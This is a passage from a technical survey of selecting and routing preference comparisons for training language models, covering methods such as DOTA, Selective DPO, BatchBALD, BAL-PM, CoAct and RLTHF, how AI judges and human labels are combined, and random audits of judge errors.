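|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Random 30% | 5.82 | 39.3 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | DOTA's 30% | 5.97 | 42.8 | 61.9 |
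| Llama-3-8B | All | 19.80 | 42.4 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Random 30% | 3.29 | 49.4 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | DOTA's 30% | 3.42 | 52.6 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | All | 10.95 | 52.9 | 72.7 |

DOTA's claimed threefold saving in computation is relative to using every question. Random selection saves slightly more, so DOTA's contribution is a higher score than random selection with almost the same computation. A reward model supplied every label, so the saving is not in human labels. With human annotators, DOTA would need labels throughout selection to update the group scores.

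Balancing high scores with exploration seems to help. On Llama-3-8B, always sampling the highest-scoring group scored 40.9 on the objective benchmarks, while DOTA scored 42.8. Sampling every group equally scored 39.7, so covering the pool evenly added little here.

The evidence for the embedding step is less clear. Without it, the open-ended score for Llama-3-8B fell from 61.9 to 60.4, still well above random selection. But another table gives ordinary embeddings and random selection exactly the same objective scores on all three models tested, and nearly the same amount of computation, which suggests a reporting error.

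### Changing the pool

Instead of choosing from a fixed pool, a developer can remove weak prompts or write new ones. RIP drops prompts whose rejected responses are poor. When a capable model writes a terrible response, the prompt itself may be unclear or impossible to answer, and choosing a different pair of responses wouldn't fix that. RIP is compatible with DRTS, which deliberately selects poor responses to reject, because DRTS compares responses to the same prompt while RIP compares prompts. RIP depends on knowing which response was rejected, so it can only filter data that has already been judged and doesn't reduce annotation.

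The eva method adds prompts by modifying ones that have proved informative. This could help when the pool has few useful prompts left, but it could also make the data less diverse if many new prompts are variations on a few old ones.

### Easy pairs first

A curriculum orders training examples, usually from easy to hard. Curry-DPO, which Pattnaik and colleagues proposed in 2024, starts with pairs in which one response is clearly better and moves on to pairs that are closer in quality. Ordering alone doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, because training still uses every comparison. Ordering becomes a kind of selection only if training stops before it reaches the hard pairs.

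"Easy" can also describe the prompt. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) separates the difficulty of a prompt from the difficulty of telling its two responses apart. A simple question may have two almost equally good answers, while one of two attempts at a hard proof may be obviously wrong.

DOTA's experiments include Curry-DPO as a baseline, which scored only about 0.1 points above random selection on the objective benchmarks with Llama-3-8B. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues say they sorted the pairs in ascending order of reward gap, which puts the closest and therefore hardest pairs first, although they say they intended an easy-to-hard order. If the description is accurate, the result doesn't test Curry-DPO's idea.

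### Examples that are too hard

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a better test of ordering in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They measured difficulty by splitting a labeled dataset in half, training a model with DPO on each half, and computing its loss on the other half. They did this for three random splits and averaged the losses. A comparison is hard by this measure if models trained on other comparisons still favor the rejected response.

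They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the data in three ways: in random order, from easy to hard, and on only the easy part in random order. In the easy-to-hard runs, performance declined when training reached the hard examples. The easy part worked about as well shuffled as sorted, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard examples.

Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, keeps the easiest half of UltraFeedback. It raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1 percent with ordinary DPO to 27.1 percent for Mistral-7B, and from 18.2 to 24.9 percent for Llama-3-8B. SimPO reached 21.5 and 22.0 percent with the full dataset, so changing the training algorithm gave more than half of the same improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to produce longer responses.

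It also uses more resources than it saves. Every comparison needs a label before the method can measure its difficulty, and the six extra models take as much DPO training as three passes over the full dataset.

Gao and colleagues attribute the harm to limited model capacity. In a test with Qwen 2.5 models, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter model also did somewhat better with its own difficulty ranking than with one from the 3-billion-parameter model.

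Wrong labels are another possible cause of the harm. Reversing the labels on the hardest 40 percent of examples didn't help, but it would have helped only if more than half of those labels were wrong. If 30 percent were wrong, reversing them all would leave 70 percent wrong. A more informative test reversed only the labels that didn't match a reward model's preference. This improved ordinary DPO by less than 1 point, so simple labeling mistakes probably explain little of the harm. Reversing labels can't fix pairs in which neither response is clearly better, though.

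### Is harder better?

DOTA favors comparisons that the model gets wrong, while Selective DPO discards many of them. The two methods differ partly in when they measure difficulty. DOTA uses the current model, which may get a comparison wrong only because it hasn't learned it yet. Selective DPO checks which comparisons models still get wrong after training on similar data.

Suppose three comparisons have these DPO losses:

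| Comparison | Loss now | Loss after training on other data |
|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Not learned yet | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Too hard or mislabeled | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The drop in loss identifies the comparison that the model can learn from, although neither paper tests this score. Ranking by current loss can't distinguish the last two, and keeping comparisons with low loss after training can't distinguish the first two.

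The source of the responses may also matter. In DOTA, the model being trained writes both responses, so even a difficult comparison involves text the model can produce. The UltraFeedback responses Gao and colleagues used come from other models, and some may differ greatly from anything the trained model would write. This could explain why using the whole pool did no harm in DOTA's experiments but clearly hurt in those of Gao and colleagues. Running their filter on responses from the model being trained would test this.

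## Keeping a batch of comparisons varied

Most selection rules score each comparison separately, but developers buy labels in batches, because retraining after every label takes too long and several annotators can work at once. Near-copies of the highest-scoring comparison score almost as high, so the top of the ranking can fill up with comparisons whose labels all provide the same information.

### What a near-copy is worth

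The information matrix from D-optimal design shows the cost. Suppose a reward model has two features, accuracy and friendliness, and the matrix starts as the identity, with a determinant of 1. Every comparison in the pool is a close call between responses that differ by 2 in one feature, so its label adds $0.25 \times 2^2 = 1$ unit of information about that feature. Any one of these comparisons raises the determinant to 2, so they all have the same score. But the value of two labels depends on which features they cover:

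$$\det\begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = 3, \qquad \det\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix} = 4.$$

The left matrix comes from two labels about accuracy, and the right one comes from one label about each feature. The gap between their determinants grows with batch size. Ten labels about accuracy raise the determinant to 11, while five about each feature raise it to 36.

Comparisons that share a prompt are especially likely to overlap. Three responses A, B and C form three pairs, but the feature difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. Because $m$ responses have at most $m-1$ independent feature differences, the 435 pairs among 30 responses cover at most 29 directions. Melikidze and colleagues' system avoids this overlap by selecting exactly one pair for each prompt in a batch, although two different prompts can still be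 nearly identical.

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used BALD, the mutual-information score, to pick batches of 320 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. BALD sometimes picked the same post more than ten times in one batch, and only about 70 percent of the prompts in its batches were distinct.

### Scoring the labels together

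Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, addressed the problem for image classification. BALD adds up the information from each label as if the labels had nothing in common. BatchBALD instead measures the information in all the labels together. For $b$ comparisons and an ensemble of $K$ models, this is

$$I = H(c_1, \dots, c_b) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{b} h(p_{k,i}),$$

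where $c_i$ is the annotator's choice on comparison $i$, $p_{k,i}$ is model $k$'s prediction for it, and $H$ is the entropy of the whole set of choices.

Suppose four models predict 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for a comparison already in the batch, and there are two options for the next one:

| Predictions for the next comparison | BALD, both labels | BatchBALD, both labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.06 bits | 0.74 bits |
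| 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.06 bits | 1.06 bits |

In the first row, every model gives an 82 percent chance that the two labels match, so the first label makes the second partly predictable. In the second row, the first label doesn't help to predict the second. BatchBALD therefore treats comparisons as similar when the ensemble predicts that their labels will be correlated, even if one is about taxes and the other about poetry. The copy in the first row still adds 0.21 bits to the 0.53 from the first label, because one noisy label leaves some uncertainty about which models are right.

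Checking every batch would take far too long, so BatchBALD adds one item at a time, choosing the one that raises the joint score most. Kirsch and colleagues prove that this greedy method reaches at least 63 percent of the best possible score. The joint entropy still takes a lot of computation, since ten comparisons have 1,024 possible sets of labels and 320 have about $10^{96}$. Kirsch and colleagues list all the possibilities for roughly the first four items and then estimate the entropy from 10,000 samples. Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023), in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*, offer an approximation that takes less computation for large batches.

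Small ensembles also limit BatchBALD. Labels can't provide more information than it takes to identify the right model, which is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, for ten equally plausible models. Once a batch approaches that limit, adding comparisons has almost no effect on its score, so BatchBALD has little basis for choosing the rest of a batch of 320.

Kirsch and colleagues tested BatchBALD on handwritten digits, with every image appearing three times with slight noise. With batches of ten, BALD did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD still did well. On the original digits, BatchBALD reached 95 percent accuracy with a median of 200 labels, compared with 250 for BALD.

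The advantage has been less clear for preference data. In Shen and colleagues' benchmark, BatchBALD did worse than D-optimal selection. In their two-dimensional test, its choices were varied but followed no clear pattern. Shen and colleagues suggest that D-optimal selection is more robust because it needs a prior only for the last layer's weights, while BatchBALD needs one for the whole network.

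### Spreading out gradients

BADGE, from Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, also began as a method for classification. Applied to comparisons, it would work like this:

1. For each unlabeled comparison, assume that the annotator will pick the response the model favors.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for that label with respect to the last layer's weights.
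3. Add comparisons to the batch at random, one at a time, with probability proportional to the squared distance between a comparison's gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch.

In BADGE, the gradient for a comparison with feature difference $z$ and predicted probability $p$ has length $\min(p, 1-p)\,\|z\|$. Comparisons with predictable outcomes therefore have short gradients, which lie close together near zero, so few of them enter the batch. If the batch contains a comparison with gradient $(1, 0)$, the squared distance to it is 0.02 from a near-copy with gradient $(0.9, 0.1)$ and 2 from a comparison with gradient $(0, 1)$, so BADGE is 100 times as likely to pick the second. The method needs no setting to balance uncertainty against variety, because distance depends on both the length and the direction of the gradients.

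However, the assumed label causes a problem when the model rates both responses as almost equally likely to win. Suppose two comparisons have nearly identical feature differences, but the model gives the first response a 51 percent chance of winning in one and a 49 percent chance in the other. The assumed labels are then opposite, so the gradients point in opposite directions and BADGE treats the comparisons as very different. Preference data has many close calls, so this could matter more than it did in image classification. The information matrix doesn't have this problem because $zz^\top$ is the same for $z$ and $-z$, and neither does the gradient matrix in *ActiveDPO*.

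### Covering the pool

A core-set is a small set of examples that represents a larger pool. The usual way to build one in active learning, which Ash and colleagues used as a baseline, is to repeatedly pick the example farthest from its nearest labeled neighbor. This method measures distance in the network's internal representation and doesn't use the predicted outcome, so it can request labels for comparisons that the model already predicts correctly.

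In preference data, covering the pool spreads the labels over many subjects if the representation describes prompts, but over many kinds of contrast between responses if it describes feature differences. Those contrasts may come from only a few subjects. The "Coreset" rule in Shen and colleagues' benchmark is a different method, so its results don't show how well covering the pool works for comparisons.

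Quotas by topic are a simpler form of coverage. A developer sorts the prompts into topics, gives each topic a share of the label budget, and applies the acquisition function within each topic. If mathematics makes up 10 percent of the prompts and gets 10 percent of the labels, it stays at 10 percent of the dataset even if the acquisition function scores mathematics comparisons highly. But a quota doesn't account for similarity within a topic, so the mathematics share could still go to 50 versions of one algebra problem.

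### Questions about robots

Robotics researchers faced the same problem before it came up for language models. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, asked people which of two robot movements they preferred. Computing the best next question took so long that people had to wait between answers, so the researchers generated ten questions at a time. They started with the 200 highest-scoring questions and tried several ways to reduce them to ten:

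- **Medoids:** divide the questions into ten clusters and take the most central question from each.
- **Boundary medoids:** do the same, but use only questions on the outer edge of the set.
- **Successive elimination:** find the two most similar questions, remove the one with the lower score, and repeat until ten remain.

The researchers measured similarity by the distance between feature differences. They also proved that successive elimination makes progress at a guaranteed rate, but they counted only the best question in each batch and assumed that the other nine contribute nothing. The same guarantee holds for taking the top ten questions, so it doesn't show that variety helps.

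In a later paper, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, added a method based on a determinantal point process, which they report performed best. Such a process draws a whole batch at random and makes varied batches more likely. One common version represents each comparison by a vector whose length measures how informative it is and whose direction shows what it is about. The probability of a batch is then proportional to the determinant of the matrix of inner products between its vectors. For two vectors with lengths $q_1$ and $q_2$ and an angle $\alpha$ between them, the determinant is

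$$q_1^2\, q_2^2\, \big(1 - \cos^2\alpha\big).$$

The determinant is 1 for two vectors of length 1 at right angles, but only 0.19 if they are similar, with a cosine of 0.9. With the same cosine and vectors of length 2, it is 3.04, so the process will often select comparisons that overlap somewhat if they are more informative.

An exact copy gives a determinant of 0, so this process never draws both. This version of the process also can't draw more comparisons than there are dimensions, because any larger batch has a determinant of 0. With 64 features, for example, it couldn't fill a batch of 125. D-optimal design is less strict because it effectively adds the identity to the matrix of inner products, so the two labels about accuracy in the first example scored 3 instead of 0. That is more sensible with noisy annotators, since a repeated question still teaches the model something.

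Sampling from a determinantal point process is slow. Ash and colleagues found that BADGE's simpler sampling rule gave almost the same accuracy in much less time.

### How BAL-PM works

BAL-PM, the method of Melo and colleagues, combines uncertainty about the label with variety among the prompts. It picks the comparison with the highest value of

$$U(x,y_1,y_2) + \eta\, \mathcal{H}\big(X \cup \{x\}\big),$$

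where $U$ is the BALD score, $X$ is the set of prompts already selected, and $\eta$ is a weight. $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the selected prompts in feature space, which is high when they are widely spread. Muldrew and colleagues' output entropy instead concerns the responses to a single prompt.

To estimate $U$, Melo and colleagues trained an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model's representation of each prompt and response. The same language model supplies the prompt features. With the settings they used, the entropy term reduces to

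$$\log D(x) - \psi\big(n(x)+1\big).$$

$D(x)$ is twice the distance from the prompt to its 13th-nearest neighbor in the whole pool, so it is large for unusual prompts. $n(x)$ is the number of selected prompts no farther away than that neighbor. The digamma function, $\psi$, is close to a logarithm. It makes the first selected neighbor lower the term by 1, the second by 1/2 and the third by 1/3.

Suppose A and B are comparisons on the same prompt, C is on a distant one, and $D$ is the same for all three. Leaving out the parts of the score they share, and with $\eta$ at 0.01 as in the experiments, the scores are:

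| Comparison | BALD score | BAL-PM score at first | After selecting A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, prompt 1 | 0.060 | 0.060 | selected |
| B, prompt 1 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.048 |
| C, prompt 2 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

BALD would select A and B, while BAL-PM selects A and C. If A had a BALD score of 0.070 and B had a score of 0.065, BAL-PM would select both even though they share a prompt.

BAL-PM updates the counts after every choice but recomputes $U$ only once per batch, when it retrains the ensemble. The language model processes the data only once, at the start, so a full experiment took about a day on a single GPU. The entropy term matters most at first, and the choice depends more on $U$ as the selected prompts fill the feature space.

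### Checking the 33 to 68 percent

Melo and colleagues claim that BAL-PM needs 33 to 68 percent fewer labels than random selection "in two popular human preference datasets." Both figures compare how many labels a reward model needs to predict held-out human choices equally well, measured by the average log-probability it gives to those choices. But in both cases, all the training labels came from the Reddit dataset.

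The 33 percent saving is for new Reddit comparisons. Melo and colleagues started with 92,858 comparisons that humans had already labeled, revealed the labels 320 at a time over 75 rounds, and averaged the results over five random seeds. With a 33 percent saving, BAL-PM would need about 16,000 labels to match random selection with 24,000. The saving was between 31 and 33 percent when they replaced the 7-billion-parameter language model with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. BALD had no advantage over random selection at any model size.

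The 68 percent figure comes from testing the same reward models on 2,284 comparisons between summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. All the labels selected for training came from Reddit data, so the result shows that varied Reddit data helped the reward model generalize to a different kind of text. A project collecting news comparisons might not see the same 68 percent reduction in labels. BALD also beat random selection on this test, though BAL-PM pulled ahead of BALD as the number of labels grew.

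With 24,000 labels, BAL-PM also matched a model trained on all 92,858. Most of that reduction probably isn't due to how BAL-PM selects comparisons, because random selection would have needed only about 36,000 labels if the 33 percent saving holds at this level.

Removing either the entropy term or the uncertainty term from BAL-PM's score made the results worse, so spreading labels over the prompts wasn't enough on its own. Replacing BALD with total uncertainty also hurt the results, which fits the high disagreement among annotators. BAL-PM beat three variants of BALD that add variety by drawing comparisons at random, favoring those with higher scores. Melo and colleagues also added the entropy term to two other selection rules, and it improved both.

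However, the pool was unusually repetitive. It had only about 14,000 distinct prompts, with more than six comparisons per prompt on average, so BAL-PM had many repeats to avoid. BAL-PM may save less for a developer who collects one comparison per prompt, since that pool has no such repeats. The experiments also used a validation set of 33,083 labeled comparisons to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Every method had access to this set, but a project short of labels wouldn't have that many to set aside.

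Melo and colleagues didn't use the reward models to train a language model. They argue that better predictions lead to better language models, and support this with a simulation in which prompts and responses are numbers between 0 and 1.

### Outliers

A comparison can differ from the rest of the pool because it covers something important and rare, or because the prompt is gibberish. Distance alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. If a pool has values between 0 and 10 and a single value at 100, a core-set method that starts at 0 will pick 100 next.

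BAL-PM is less extreme because it uses the logarithm of the distance. A prompt whose neighbors are ten times as far away scores $\log 10 = 2.3$ higher in the entropy term, which is about the same size as the penalty for having five selected neighbors. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that nonsensical prompts could score highly if they are scattered through the feature space. They expect better language models to group such prompts together, so that selecting a few would lower the scores of the rest.

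D-optimal selection can also favor outliers, particularly in the approximate version that Shen and colleagues use. Suppose 100 equally informative comparisons in a pool involve one feature and a single comparison involves another. Each of the 100 has a relative score of 0.01, while the single one has a score of 1. Choosing the single comparison is useful if the rare feature is a safety problem, but wastes a label if it is a formatting error.

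One safeguard is to remove broken prompts before selection. Another is to take the center of each cluster, as in Bıyık and Sadigh's medoid method, although gibberish can still form its own cluster. Their boundary version would make the problem worse because it is designed to select extremes.

### Features that miss the point

Every measure of variety depends on a definition of similarity. BAL-PM's entropy term uses only the prompts, so it penalizes a second comparison on the same prompt even if the first pair of responses differs in accuracy and the second in politeness. It can also treat two prompts as different because one is formal and the other casual, even if the annotator has to answer the same question about the responses to both.

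Ash and colleagues found that in image classification, the core-set method worked well when the network's design suited images, but often did worse than random selection on complex data when it didn't. The poorly suited network's internal representation wasn't meaningful, so examples that were far apart in it didn't differ in any useful way. Ash and colleagues also found that variety tended to help more early in training and uncertainty more later.

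Pretrained language models provide much better features than those networks had, but these features may not be the right ones for preferences. Shen and colleagues ask whether the representations that best capture human values differ from those best for generating text. For example, a representation that groups prompts by subject could be excellent for predicting the next word but fail to separate honest answers from flattering ones.

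### Variety from random selection

Random selection gives a lot of variety without using any features. If the comparisons in Melo and colleagues' pool were spread evenly over its 14,000 prompts, a random batch of 320 would contain about 316 distinct prompts, or 99 percent. The figure for BALD was only about 70 percent. Much of what a diversity term adds to BALD may therefore be variety that BALD removed. Random selection falls behind over many batches because it doesn't track earlier choices. After 14,000 labels, it would have covered only about two thirds of the prompts.

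Using smaller batches is another simple way to reduce redundancy, and it helped D-optimal selection in Shen and colleagues' tests. But batch size had no clear effect on the other selection rules, so near-copies within a batch were probably not the main reason those rules did worse.

Oh and colleagues leave tests of diversity-based selection in online DPO to future work. BAL-PM achieved its gains on a fixed pool of summaries with many repeated prompts, so they don't show whether a diversity term would beat random selection when the model being trained writes new responses in every round.

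## Deciding which comparisons need a human

An acquisition function selects which comparisons to label. If an AI judge can label the whole pool cheaply, the developer instead has to decide which comparisons still need a person's judgment. Routing means making that decision separately for each comparison.

A human label helps only if it corrects the AI judge, so the comparisons to send to a human are those the judge is likely to get wrong. These aren't simply the hard ones, because close calls are often true ties and confident verdicts can be wrong.

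Several signals could show where the AI judge needs correcting:

- **Confidence** is the probability that the AI judge gives to its own verdict.
- **Consistency** is how often a model gives the same answer when asked again.
- **Disagreement with a reward model** means that a reward model favors the response the AI judge rejected.
- **Predicted benefit** is how much a human label would be expected to improve the final result.

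### Routing by confidence

In ADPO, the threshold method for DPO, the model being trained labels pairs with large implicit margins itself, which already amounts to routing by a kind of confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests routing by confidence on much newer models, but sends doubtful cases to a stronger AI judge instead of a person. JEV is an inexpensive service that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. The system keeps JEV's verdict if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise uses GPT-6 Astra's. On 1,610 held-out preference pairs, it sent 31 percent to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone.

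A confidence threshold still misses many errors. On preference pairs, 12 to 21 percent of JEV's errors had a confidence of at least 0.9, as did 25 to 41 percent of GPT-6's. A developer who kept all of GPT-6's labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 and sent the rest to people would miss at least a quarter of its errors. JEV's confidence was also less informative when the wrong answer was written more elaborately. On those pairs, a randomly chosen error had lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct verdict 76 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent when both answers were written in the same style.

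*Trust or Escalate* (2024) uses human labels to set the threshold so that the verdicts it accepts agree with people at a guaranteed rate. The guarantee applies only on average, so if 90 percent of the accepted verdicts agree with people, the 10 percent that don't could all be about the same subject.

### CoAct: asking the model eight times

Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CoAct*, a paper from the ACL conference, use consistency. Their method has no separate AI judge, because the model being trained labels its own responses:

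1. The model answers each question eight times.
2. The most common final answer supplies the preferred response, and the least common supplies the rejected one.
3. If the most common answer appears at least four or five times, depending on the dataset, the label counts as reliable.
4. An outside annotator checks 150 comparisons with the least consistent answers and 150 from the reliable group.
5. The model trains on the checked labels and the remaining reliable ones.

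The 150 from the reliable group are those whose questions are farthest, in the model's internal representation, from questions it is known to have labeled correctly. The method also has the model write new questions similar to those it labeled correctly. The 300 checked labels made up 17 to 35 percent of the training data in each of four rounds.

No person labeled anything in the main experiments. GPT-5 checked the comparisons with the correct answers in front of it, so the labels were new but not human. These are the accuracies of Llama-3-8B after the last round:

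| Dataset | Random selection | Best other active rule | CoAct, checked labels only | Full CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 34.6% | 39.4% | 36.4% | 43.6% |
| MATH, competition problems | 12.1% | 13.1% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| WebInstruct, physics | 9.6% | 14.9% | 13.5% | 16.0% |

The full CoAct method beat every baseline, but most of its advantage seems to come from the extra training data. With only the checked labels, it did worse than the best competing selection rule on all three datasets. No baseline combined self-labeled comparisons with randomly chosen checked ones, a test that would have isolated the effect of routing. The baseline that the paper attributes to Muldrew and colleagues picks the comparisons with the smallest implicit margins, but their rule picks those with the largest.

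With Qwen3-4B, CoAct beat random selection by about 1 point on GSM8K, 5 on MATH and 10 on WebInstruct. The WebInstruct test has 156 questions, so one question is worth 0.6 points.

A theorem in the paper estimates how much information the unchecked AI labels provide. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of them are wrong at random, each provides at most $(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times the information of a correct label. At an error rate of 20 percent that is 0.36, so 700 AI labels provide at most as much information as about 250 correct ones. The proof uses this upper limit as the exact value, which is correct only for ties, so the theorem overstates the benefit of the AI labels. It also assumes that errors are random, which is false for a judge with a consistent bias.

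### RLTHF: asking where a reward model disagrees

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) starts with GPT-4o's labels for a whole dataset and trains a reward model on them. The labels that the reward model fails to fit often contradict the pattern in the rest. For each comparison, RLTHF calculates the reward model's predicted margin in favor of the response GPT-4o chose. It keeps the labels with large positive margins and reverses those with strongly negative margins without human review. Among the rest, people label comparisons starting from the most negative margin.

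RLTHF trains the next reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the least doubtful AI labels, which are those with the highest margins. After several rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset for DPO.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's dialogues and on Reddit summaries, using human labels for 6 and 7 percent of the comparisons. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was 89.6 percent on the dialogues, up from GPT-4o's 74.7 percent, and 88.0 percent on the summaries, up from 78.8 percent. When humans labeled 6 percent of each dataset, the gain was about 16 times as large on the dialogues and 5 times as large on the summaries as when the comparisons were chosen at random.

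They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared its responses with those from before DPO:

| Source of the labels | Dialogues, win rate | Summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

It isn't clear how much of this comes from routing. In a test on the dialogues, starting from GPT-4o mini's labels, RLTHF reached 87.7 percent accuracy after five rounds. Without repeating the human labels or leaving out doubtful AI labels, it reached 75.8 percent, almost the same as the 75.7 percent it reached with no human labels. The description of the random baseline mentions neither step, so randomly chosen human labels might have done much better with the same treatment.

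The human labels also came from the existing datasets. The researchers trained a reward model on all of them, then reversed the labels it disagreed with, which were 25 percent of the dialogue labels and 20 percent of the summary labels. They used the altered labels in place of annotators and as the correct answers in the accuracy tests. DPO worked better with the altered labels than with the originals. But the alteration removed many of the human choices that a reward model can't reproduce, which favors a method that uses a reward model to find errors. New labels from people would contain more of those choices, so RLTHF would probably gain less from them.

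### Dividing a budget between scores and comparisons

A developer can also choose what to ask a person. A full label, such as a score from 1 to 25, takes more work than saying which of two AI-generated scores is closer to the truth. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proposes Preference-Calibrated Active Learning (PCAL) for dividing a budget between full labels and these comparisons. PCAL estimates a statistic, such as the relation between hedging words and politeness, and doesn't train a language model.

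The idea is to use human labels to measure the AI's error. Suppose an AI system scores the politeness of 10,000 emails and the average is 15. People score a random 100 of them, and the AI's scores for those 100 are 2 points too high on average. The corrected estimate is 13. The precision of this estimate depends on how much the AI's errors vary between emails, so if the error is fairly steady, few human scores are needed to correct it.

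The estimate becomes more precise if people score more of the emails on which the AI's errors are hard to predict. To keep this from distorting the average, each human score is weighted by one divided by the email's chance of selection, so an email with a 10 percent chance counts ten times. A comparison gives part of the information that a human score gives. If two AI systems give scores of 10 and 16 and a person says that 16 is closer to the true score, the true score is above 13.

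PCAL uses an initial set of full labels to estimate how much each kind of label would reduce the variance of the final result. It then gives every item a probability of receiving a full label, a comparison or nothing. In a simpler version with the same probabilities for all items, comparisons belong in the mix if

$$\rho > \frac{e_1 - e_3}{e_2 - e_3},$$

where $\rho$ is the price of a full label divided by that of a comparison. The numbers $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ measure the information in a full label, in a comparison and in the AI scores alone. If a full label adds 10 units to the AI scores and a comparison adds 2, it makes sense to buy some comparisons once a full label costs more than five times as much. Dong and colleagues also prove that comparisons can't replace full labels entirely when full labels contain information that the comparisons lack.

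The test of PCAL used 5,512 online requests that five people each had already scored for politeness. The full labels were looked up and the comparisons were calculated from them, so nobody chose between two AI scores. PCAL gave narrower 90 percent confidence intervals than spending the budget only on full labels, and the intervals still contained the right value about 90 percent of the time. However, the method used 1,000 additional full labels to plan the allocation, which were not counted in the budget or used in the final estimate.

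In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) had earlier used an AI's confidence in its labels to choose which items people should label. Their method needed over 25 percent fewer human labels to estimate statistics about politeness, stance and bias, and its confidence intervals remained valid even if the AI labels were poor.

### When the AI judge is confidently wrong

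Routing is hard when an AI judge makes the same mistake throughout the data with high confidence. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gives a possible example. Two people compared 30 pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. They preferred the formatted version 57 percent of the time, while four of the five AI judges preferred it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. The human sample is tiny, and the two people agreed on only 53 percent of the pairs.

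Suppose such a judge labels 10,000 comparisons and, in 1,000 of them, confidently prefers a worse answer because of its formatting. If a developer sends the 1,000 least confident labels to human reviewers, they will see none of these mistakes. DPO may then exaggerate the bias, as it did with section headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment.

Asking the judge again doesn't help if it repeats the mistake. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that these repeated errors don't become rarer as models grow, and that existing detection methods struggle with them. RLTHF can miss them too, because its reward model learns from the AI judge's labels and can pick up the judge's preference for formatting. The mistakes then have large positive margins, and RLTHF keeps them as reliable training data. It works better for isolated mistakes that contradict the rest of the labels.

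A second AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared JEV with three other AI judges on tasks that people had already graded. On JEV's most confident errors, the other judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0 percent of the time, compared with 50.3 percent if errors were independent. Some of these errors may reflect a different reading of the grading scale, but a developer who wants to match human judgments would still need to correct them. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports more encouraging results, finding that repeated errors often differ between models. Its remedy also examines a second model's internal representation, which may reveal more than that model's verdict.

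Selecting comparisons by predicted benefit could expose a systematic error in the AI judge if the system learns to predict human choices from human labels. But those labels must include some comparisons on which the judge was confident, and a rule that sends humans only the comparisons on which the judge is uncertain never collects them.

### Random audits

In a random audit, people check a random sample of the AI judge's labels, regardless of the judge's confidence. If 2 percent of the confident labels are wrong and the people checking them make no mistakes, an audit of 150 confident labels has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. For an error that affects 0.2 percent of labels, the same chance requires checking about 1,500.

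Human mistakes make this much harder. If people pick the worse response 20 percent of the time, they will disagree with 20 percent of the AI judge's labels when the judge is always right, and with 21.2 percent when 2 percent of its labels are wrong. Distinguishing these rates reliably would take several thousand labels. The developer can reduce this noise by asking several people about each comparison, or can look for a pattern in the disagreements, such as more of them on formatted answers.

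*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct an audit for human mistakes. If people's error rate is known to be 20 percent and they disagree with the AI judge on 21.2 percent of comparisons, the judge's error rate is $(0.212 - 0.2)/(0.8 - 0.2)$, or 2 percent. This works only if people's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. If both favor longer answers, they will make the same wrong choices and the audit will underestimate the judge's error rate.

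An audit also goes out of date. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that an AI judge's error rate on one system's output doesn't generally apply to another's, and recommends auditing random samples with known selection probabilities. The paper is about evaluation and doesn't test this proposal with live AI judges, but the same concern applies to preference data because the responses change as the model trains.

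Neither CoAct nor RLTHF measures whether a random audit improves the trained model. RLTHF has users check fewer than 0.1 percent of the comparisons, taken from the labels it rates most reliable, to make sure GPT-4o has broadly understood the task. RLTHF reports no major mismatch, but a check of that size could easily miss a narrower bias.

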